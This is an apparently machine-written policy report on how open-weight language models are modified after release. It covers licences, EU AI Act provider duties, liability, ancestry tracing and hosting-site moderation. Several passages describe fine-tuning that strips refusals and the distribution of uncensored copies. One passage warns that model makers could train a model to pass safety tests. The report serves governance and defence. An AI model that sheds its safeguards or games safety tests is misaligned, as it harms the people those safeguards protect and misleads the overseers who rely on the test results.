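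Use restrictions disappear even more often when people build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 362,424 links between models and GitHub applications and found that 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. In 85% of these conflicts, the application had a permissive licence and the model had one written for machine learning, a type that often restricts use. Only 0.4% of applications using such models kept a licence of that type.

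The 35.5% figure probably overstates the number of breaches. The researchers looked for code that loads a model, and such code often just downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. In that case, the application's maker may not be distributing the model, and Gemma's duty to pass on the terms applies only to distribution. The result also depends on how a conflict is defined. A European Union compatibility table flagged only 3.2% of the links, although it has no rules for the special terms of machine-learning licences.

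People neglect even permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and notices. In the 2026 audit, 95.8% of 4,077 permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text. When a model had complete notices, only 5.75% of applications kept them. This suggests that ethical clauses, like copyright notices, often disappear through carelessness rather than because people object to them.

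Better tools could fix some of these licensing problems. A program that Jewitt and colleagues built in 2025 found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. Some redistributors already list the correct licence. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a compressed copy of Meta's model, still lists the Muse Model License.

Fear of lawsuits seems to give people little reason to comply with a model licence's use restrictions. There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking them. The recent AI lawsuits that Jewitt and colleagues discuss, such as *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concern training data. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of enforcement. Some companies may still comply or settle disputes privately, which would leave no public record.

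### Who bears the burden?

Critics object that use restrictions mostly burden honest people, because criminals ignore them. A bank will pay lawyers to read the terms and may pick another model if they are unclear. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union, so a hospital in Lyon that wants to adapt one to read scans has to obey. Unclear terms can also discourage harmless work. Meta has had to explain that developers may fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the policy.

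Defenders can reply that a licence is useful even if it doesn't stop fraudsters. It gives a developer grounds to act against identifiable companies with something to lose, and to ask a hosting site to take down a copy that breaks the terms. A few intermediaries also handle a large share of downloads, so persuading them to keep the terms would affect many users.

That reply is strongest for harmful uses that are legal. Fraud is a crime regardless of the licence, but a company may be free to sell a surveillance system in a country with weak privacy laws, and a licence could give the developer a way to object. People also disagree most about whether to forbid these legal uses. The Gemma terms, for example, prohibit sexual chatbots, which Hartford would count as a legitimate use by adults. An honest company that wants to build one for adults has to use another model, even if its product is legal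 and harms nobody.

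## Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

In the European Union, people who fine-tune a general-purpose AI model rarely take on the legal duties of a model developer. Those who use the modified model to build or run a recruitment tool or medical device will have duties because of that use, but most of these duties start in late 2027 or 2028. It is much less clear who must compensate people harmed by a modified model.

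### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a model's "provider", the person or company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act says that a model can be fine-tuned into a new one, but doesn't say when the person or company that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider.

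The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier, the EU's term for someone who changes a model that another party released, as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that it used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

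For many language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta describes Llama-3.1-8B as having 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. Training it therefore took about $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning it once on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens takes $2.4 \times 10^{17}$, a millionth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, a modifier would need 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion such examples.

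The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta's model card reports 1.46 million chip-hours for this model. If the chips ran at half their top speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the first estimate. The chips probably ran well below half speed. The difference between the estimates doesn't matter to a hobbyist, but it could determine whether a company near the threshold becomes a provider.

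Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took use a fallback threshold. It is a third of $10^{23}$ operations (about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$) for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of $10^{25}$ (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$) for one with systemic risk. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose above $10^{23}$ operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Most such models took more computation than these minimums, so the fallback is usually stricter than the real threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would be about seven times lower. A developer's secrecy can therefore lower the amount of computation at which others become providers, although the 10,000-example fine-tune would still fall short by a factor of about 140,000.

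Merging is harder to classify. Averaging two models takes almost no computation, but the guidelines include the computation used to train the original models when determining whether the merged model poses systemic risk. They don't specify whether the one-third test also includes it. If it does, someone who averages two popular models on a laptop could become a provider.

The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a model that several people modify in turn. If three people each use a fifth of the original computation, together they add 60%, but none of them crosses the threshold alone.

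### Duties above the threshold

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and summary of training data have to cover only the new data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests that a third party who significantly changes such a model must comply at once. A company that retrains an old model could then have duties before the original developer does.

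Providers who release a model openly are exempt from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemptions, they must publish the weights and basic information about the model, charge nothing for it, and let anyone use, change and share it.

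According to the European Commission, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users doesn't qualify. That seems to exclude Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A licence with ethical restrictions may qualify if the restrictions are proportionate and address significant risks to safety, security or fundamental rights.

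The Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. Their architecture is, but the published files don't show whether anyone retested the model's refusals after fine-tuning.

The Act also counts a model as supplied to the market only if the supply is part of "a commercial activity", which can include giving the model away for free. A hobbyist who shares a modified model for fun may therefore have no duties as a provider, however much training the modification took.

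The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These powers apply to providers, so they don't cover most people who fine-tune models.

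The rule could still change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of downstream modifiers. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

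### Is computation the right test?

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its behaviour has changed. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 everyday examples was enough to undo a Llama model's refusals. Even at 500 tokens per example, this would take $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Conversely, a company that trained the same model on 6 trillion tokens of scientific text would become a provider even if the model still refused everything it had refused before.

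A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because refusals and opinions aren't part of the Commission's test. A small model that stops refusing is no more general or capable than before. Removing refusals might count if the model has systemic risk, since doing so to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably changes that risk a lot. The guidelines leave room for this argument because the one-third figure is only indicative. However, a Commission FAQ presents the figure more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it.

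Another reason the guidelines give for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller modifications. If so, the developer of a model with systemic risk should consider ordinary fine-tuning in its risk assessment, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Developers of smaller models have no comparable duty under the Act.

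The main advantage of the one-third rule is that people can usually work out their legal position before they start training. A rule based on safety scores would be less predictable because the scores are noisy. The one-third rule also exempts small adapters, which helps because regulators could not usefully read a file on each of the tens of thousands of derivatives that people publish every year.

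California considered a different approach in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over both their models and derivatives of them, unless the fine-tuning used more than a set amount of computation. This would have given developers a reason to make safeguards harder to remove. But nobody knows how to make refusals survive fine-tuning, so the bill might mainly have discouraged developers from publishing weights.

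A better option is to require new tests when someone uses a modified model where mistakes could seriously hurt people. A hospital's supplier would have to test the modified model it sells, but a hobbyist would not have to test anything. Khan and colleagues' study of 100 models supports this approach because it found that a base model's safety scores were a poor guide to the safety of its derivatives. The AI Act will require something similar for some uses.

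### Medicine and employment

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is the product built with the model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the test for whether a change shifts responsibility is different for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of its purpose, even if little training went into it.

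Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 past hiring decisions and sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, though not of a new model. It will have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

An employer that buys the tool is a "deployer". Under Article 26 of the Act, it will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool to help make decisions about them. It needn't run new safety tests, so it depends heavily on the provider having tested the tool.

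Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a general chatbot. Draft guidance described by Mayer Brown treats a ranking tool as high-risk when its scores are the main basis for decisions, but does not treat a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording as high-risk.

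In medicine, responsibility depends more on the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component, and diagnostic software can be a medical device in its own right. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, does not count systems that only assist users or improve efficiency as safety components. A fine-tuned model that summarises patients' notes might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong dose in a summary could injure someone.

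The amendments also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing laws on medical devices, data protection and discrimination apply in the meantime. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

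Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited providers from marketing a system that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training as one possible safeguard and expect safeguards to withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A developer is therefore probably not at fault if someone else retrains its model to remove the safeguards. That person may be at fault if they put the retrained model on the market as part of an app, however little computation the retraining took. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone counts as a system.

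### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 140 times the number used to train Llama-3.1-8B. The count includes the original training and later fine-tuning, but the law applies only to developers who used that much computation themselves, so someone who makes a small change to another company's model is not covered. A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

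New York's RAISE Act also focuses on the largest developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a company could not avoid the law just by training a smaller copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

China mainly regulates services. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* make anyone who offers such a service to the public responsible for its content, even when the service runs on another company's model. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse. The model should refuse at least 95% of those tested, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

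| Place | What triggers duties | Position of someone who lightly fine-tunes a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Significant change to a model, or a high-risk use | No model duties, but possible duties for the finished system |
| California | Using more than $10^{26}$ operations | Not covered |
| New York | Developing a frontier model | Generally not covered |
| China | Offering a service to the public | Responsible for the service's answers |

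The Chinese approach is the closest to regulating value drift, because it tests a model's answers regardless of how much training was done. But the value of such a rule depends on the behaviour it preserves. China's required refusals include political ones, so a company that removed them from a model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, could not lawfully offer the result to the Chinese public.

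### Who pays for harm?

The European Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so the one-third rule doesn't determine who must compensate a victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if they had made it.

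The directive uses the threshold for a "substantial" change in product-safety rules where one exists. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and increases the danger. A small fine-tune that removed a model's refusals could well qualify, even at a millionth of the AI Act's threshold. But a company might argue that the AI Act's one-third threshold applies, and courts have yet to decide.

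Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model and publishes it for free. A company then builds it into a medical device, and the device recommends a dose that injures a patient. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist is probably not liable under it. The company is liable because it chose the component and sold the product. The original developer can argue that the unmodified model would have given a safer answer.

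If no company is in the chain, the victim may have nobody to sue under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a modified model would have to rely on national law.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and licensees divide responsibility by contract. A contract can determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but it doesn't bind an injured patient, and people who download a model from a public site rarely negotiate one.

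In the United States, this is mostly a question for state courts, which haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone else's later modification caused the harm, but the defence is weaker if they could have foreseen the modification. A developer that fine-tunes its own model before release to see what others could do with it has shown that it foresaw some modifications. That could count against the developer in court, even though such tests are among the best ways to find out whether a release is safe.

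## Can modified copies be traced, labelled or withdrawn?

Researchers can often trace a modified copy to the original model, at least when the copy's maker hasn't tried to hide the connection. Tracing could help a developer enforce a licence or a patient sue over an injury, but it doesn't show whether the copy still refuses requests the original refused. Hosting sites can label or remove copies on their own pages, but nobody can withdraw every copy.

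### Declared parents and signed files

The easiest way to find a model's parent is to read the model's page on Hugging Face, where its maker can name the parent. This method is free and covers a great many models, but it depends on the maker, who can leave the entry blank, name the wrong version or lie.

A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, but it can only show that a file is the one the developer signed. The developer runs a program that reduces the model file to a short number, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer then signs the hash with a private key that no one else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash from their own copy and check it against the signature.

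A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a model it never tested, and someone who strips out a model's refusals can sign the result. The original signature also stops matching as soon as anyone fine-tunes or compresses the model, and the mismatch looks the same whether the change was harmless or malicious. Everyone who modifies the model could sign a new statement that includes the hash of the version they started from, which would create a chain back to the original developer. The chain would show who made each claim, but the claims could still be false.

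Other cryptographic methods might eventually let developers prove more about how they trained a model. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training", which would let a developer show that it left out certain data or applied a particular safety method. Such proofs currently take far too much computing for training runs with trillions of examples.

Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers that identifies the model. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make current text watermarks undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights are more durable, but distillation can still remove them.

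### Finding the parent from the weights

Someone who doesn't trust the declared parent can compare the models directly. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) first tried an existing test that uses two models' answers to determine whether they are related. The test correctly linked 146 of 160 derivatives to their base models and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

That is good enough to check a suspected link but not to search a whole site. If the same false-alarm rate held across 2 million models, comparing one base model with all of them would produce about 830 false alarms. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives, of which the test would find about 133. (A rate based on a single false alarm is very uncertain, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

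The test also can't tell which of two related models came first. To find out, Li and colleagues add a third model from the same family, called a witness. They treat each model's weights $\theta$ as a point in space. From model $A$, they draw one arrow to model $B$ and another to the witness $W$, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

$$C(A; B, W) = \frac{(\theta_B - \theta_A) \cdot (\theta_W - \theta_A)}{\lVert \theta_B - \theta_A \rVert \, \lVert \theta_W - \theta_A \rVert}$$

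The method does this for each weight matrix and averages the results. It then repeats the calculation from $B$ and predicts that the model with the lower score is the parent.

This works because separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in almost unrelated directions. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), its child at (1, 0) and the witness, another child, at (0, 1). Draw arrows from one model to the other two. From the parent, the arrows are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the child, one arrow points to the parent and the other points partly in the same direction, so their cosine is about 0.71. In real language models, the average cosine was 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children.

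Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness at a time, it identified the parent in 1,469 of 1,542 cases (95.3%). Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%.

The 73 errors are consistent with the geometry of the models' changes from the parent. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the child's change and the witness's change, and $\lambda$ the length of the child's change divided by the witness's. The method gives the right answer only if $\rho < \lambda/2$. It can therefore fail when the child has barely changed. It failed on one lightly trained model because some witnesses had moved more than 50,000 times as far from the parent. The method can also fail when the child and the witness changed in nearly the same way. The changes in three Qwen derivatives had cosines of at least 0.9999 with one another, perhaps because their makers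 followed the same recipe. Models this similar to the child are poor witnesses, so an auditor should use several different witnesses.

Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the makers' own declarations, so the accuracy figures only measure agreement with those declarations. They didn't test deliberate concealment. For instance, reordering a network's hidden units wouldn't change its outputs but would disrupt a comparison that assumes each weight is still in the same place.

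Similarity between two models shows that they are related, but not who made a change, what data they used or how refusals changed. Ancestry can still matter for explaining drift, as with UltraMedical, whose starting point is uncertain. An auditor would have to determine whether UltraMedical was fine-tuned from Meta's instruct model or whether both came separately from the same base model. Li and colleagues' method is weaker at making this distinction, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

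### Merged, compressed and distilled copies

When Li and colleagues merged two derivatives of the same base model, their method identified the merged model as a descendant of the base at least 95.7% of the time. The method doesn't identify the two derivatives. If their changes from the base are equally large and perpendicular, the change in a plain average of the two models has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of theirs. An auditor who had both derivatives might therefore recognise them, but a model trained further from only one derivative could have the same cosine with it. Li and colleagues make no claim about merges between models from different families.

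Rounding to 8 bits had little effect on the method's accuracy. With all the witnesses, it got all 37 parent–child pairs right after the researchers compressed every model in three families. They didn't test the 4-bit formats that many people use at home.

A distilled model's teacher is harder to trace because the student learns from the teacher's answers and need not share any of its weights or its design. Casper and colleagues mention one recent method that might work across designs, but they consider distilled models, merges and deliberate concealment largely unsolved problems.

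### What a hosting site can do

A hosting site can gate a model by asking people to accept conditions before they download it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed is behind such a gate on Hugging Face. A gate may discourage casual users and can leave a record of who agreed, but it doesn't stop someone from posting the file elsewhere without one.

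The site could also require safety test results. Hugging Face already shows the results of a partner company's scan for malicious code before users download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. That scan protects the user's computer but doesn't test whether the model will explain how to make a poison.

Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an open problem, because the models vary in design and new ones appear constantly. A short test of popular families looks feasible, though. People upload as many as 210 Qwen derivatives a day, so putting 100 harmful requests to each would produce up to 21,000 answers a day. The hosting site should run the test itself and keep some requests secret, since a maker could otherwise train a model to pass.

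Hosting sites could automatically display a model's warnings on the pages of any models that list it as their parent. At present, a "Not For All Audiences" tag is part of the metadata of a single model's page, as Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes, so a copy on another page needs its own tag. Most of the Granite derivatives descended from two fine-tunes, so a warning about either could reach many models, though it would miss any whose makers hadn't declared a parent.

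### Removal and its limits

Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what a model is for. They ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for any of these. They also ban sexual content that involves minors or was made without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), which covers the 11 May 2026 version, the company may moderate other content as the technology develops. It can remove files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain about its decisions.

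Enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". It left up another by the same maker with a more neutral name, as well as other makers' models marketed for attacks, and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company had also removed only some of the models for making sexual deepfakes that a reporter sent it. If a model's description decides the outcome, makers can avoid removal by writing a blander description. GitHub considers how a project is configured as well as how it is marketed, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

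A site has more control over models that people use through its pages than over files they download. Hugging Face's Spaces let visitors run a model in a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its reported statement that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible. This claim is plainly true of a model on someone's laptop, but much less convincing for tools on the company's own site.

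Removing a file leaves the copies that other people have already made. For example, 10a Labs reports that an account called Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of models with refusals removed. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain further downstream, without saying how many. Some are on other services, such as Ollama, a program and model library for running models locally. Of the applications that 10a Labs found using models with refusals removed, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

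Announcing a removal can prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. Users organised to save them and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. An uploader who changes their mind can't legally recall copies either. ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face* explains that publishing content on Hugging Face gives every other user permanent permission to reuse and adapt it.

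The largest redistributors are worth influencing. One account, mradermacher, made 36% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, using a partly automated process and a public request page. If Hugging Face banned the account, others could take over, because compressing a model is fairly easy. Asking the account to copy the parent model's licence and warnings onto each new page seems more promising. An automated process could do this with little extra work, and the account would have less reason to move elsewhere than if it were banned.

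### Learning before the weights are public

Staged release gives developers a chance to find problems while they can still fix them for everyone. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, though developers may have used it without reporting it.

A small early trial will probably miss rare misuse. If one user in 10,000 would try a particular attack, a trial with 2,000 users has an 82% chance of including none of them ($0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.82$). With 100,000 users, that chance is almost zero. But even a large trial may underestimate misuse, because people who plan an attack can wait for the weights instead of trying it on a service that keeps records.

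Developers also learn nothing from ordinary use of a chat service about what fine-tuning will do to a model. A better intermediate stage would let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this as a rehearsal would normally not restrict the training data, so that it could see realistic misuse. It could also test each customer's modified model and learn which common kinds of data weaken refusals.

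Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which may have given defenders time to prepare but couldn't stop people from removing the safeguards once the weights were public. By early October, people had published versions that didn't refuse requests. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic had tested the model in September and found that, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

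### A label for a derivative

A short label could give people who download a derivative most of what they need to know. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest whatever a material change might have affected, instead of relying on earlier results. A label can apply the same rule to derivatives by listing which tests have been repeated and which have not. Few people who fine-tune models are legally required to publish this information, so hosting sites would have to ask for it.

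Suppose a clinic publishes its billing assistant. The label might look like this:

| Line | Example entry | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the hash of the original file | Anyone with the weights of both models and some relatives |
| Changes made | Trained on 5,000 billing questions with answers by clinic staff, then compressed to 4 bits | The clinic, or an auditor with its data and settings |
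| Tests repeated | 100 harmful requests in English: 4 unsafe answers from the parent, 7 from this file | Anyone who can run both models with the same requests, judge and settings |
| Tests not repeated | Other languages, jailbreaks, medical advice, political opinions | The hosting site, by comparing this label with the parent's |

The clinic could sign the label together with the model file, so that nobody could alter either without breaking the signature.

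The line describing the changes is the hardest to verify. An auditor could confirm that the weights changed, but not that the clinic used only the data it listed. The line should also name any model that wrote training answers, because a model trained on another model's text can pick up its traits even when the text looks harmless. If the clinic had used a chatbot to write answers and didn't list it, an outsider would probably never find out.

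Test results should apply only to the exact file tested. At full precision, Perplexity's R1 1776 answered political questions that a compressed copy refused. If another account compresses the clinic's model again, the site should move every result on the new copy's label to "tests not repeated" until someone runs the tests on that file.
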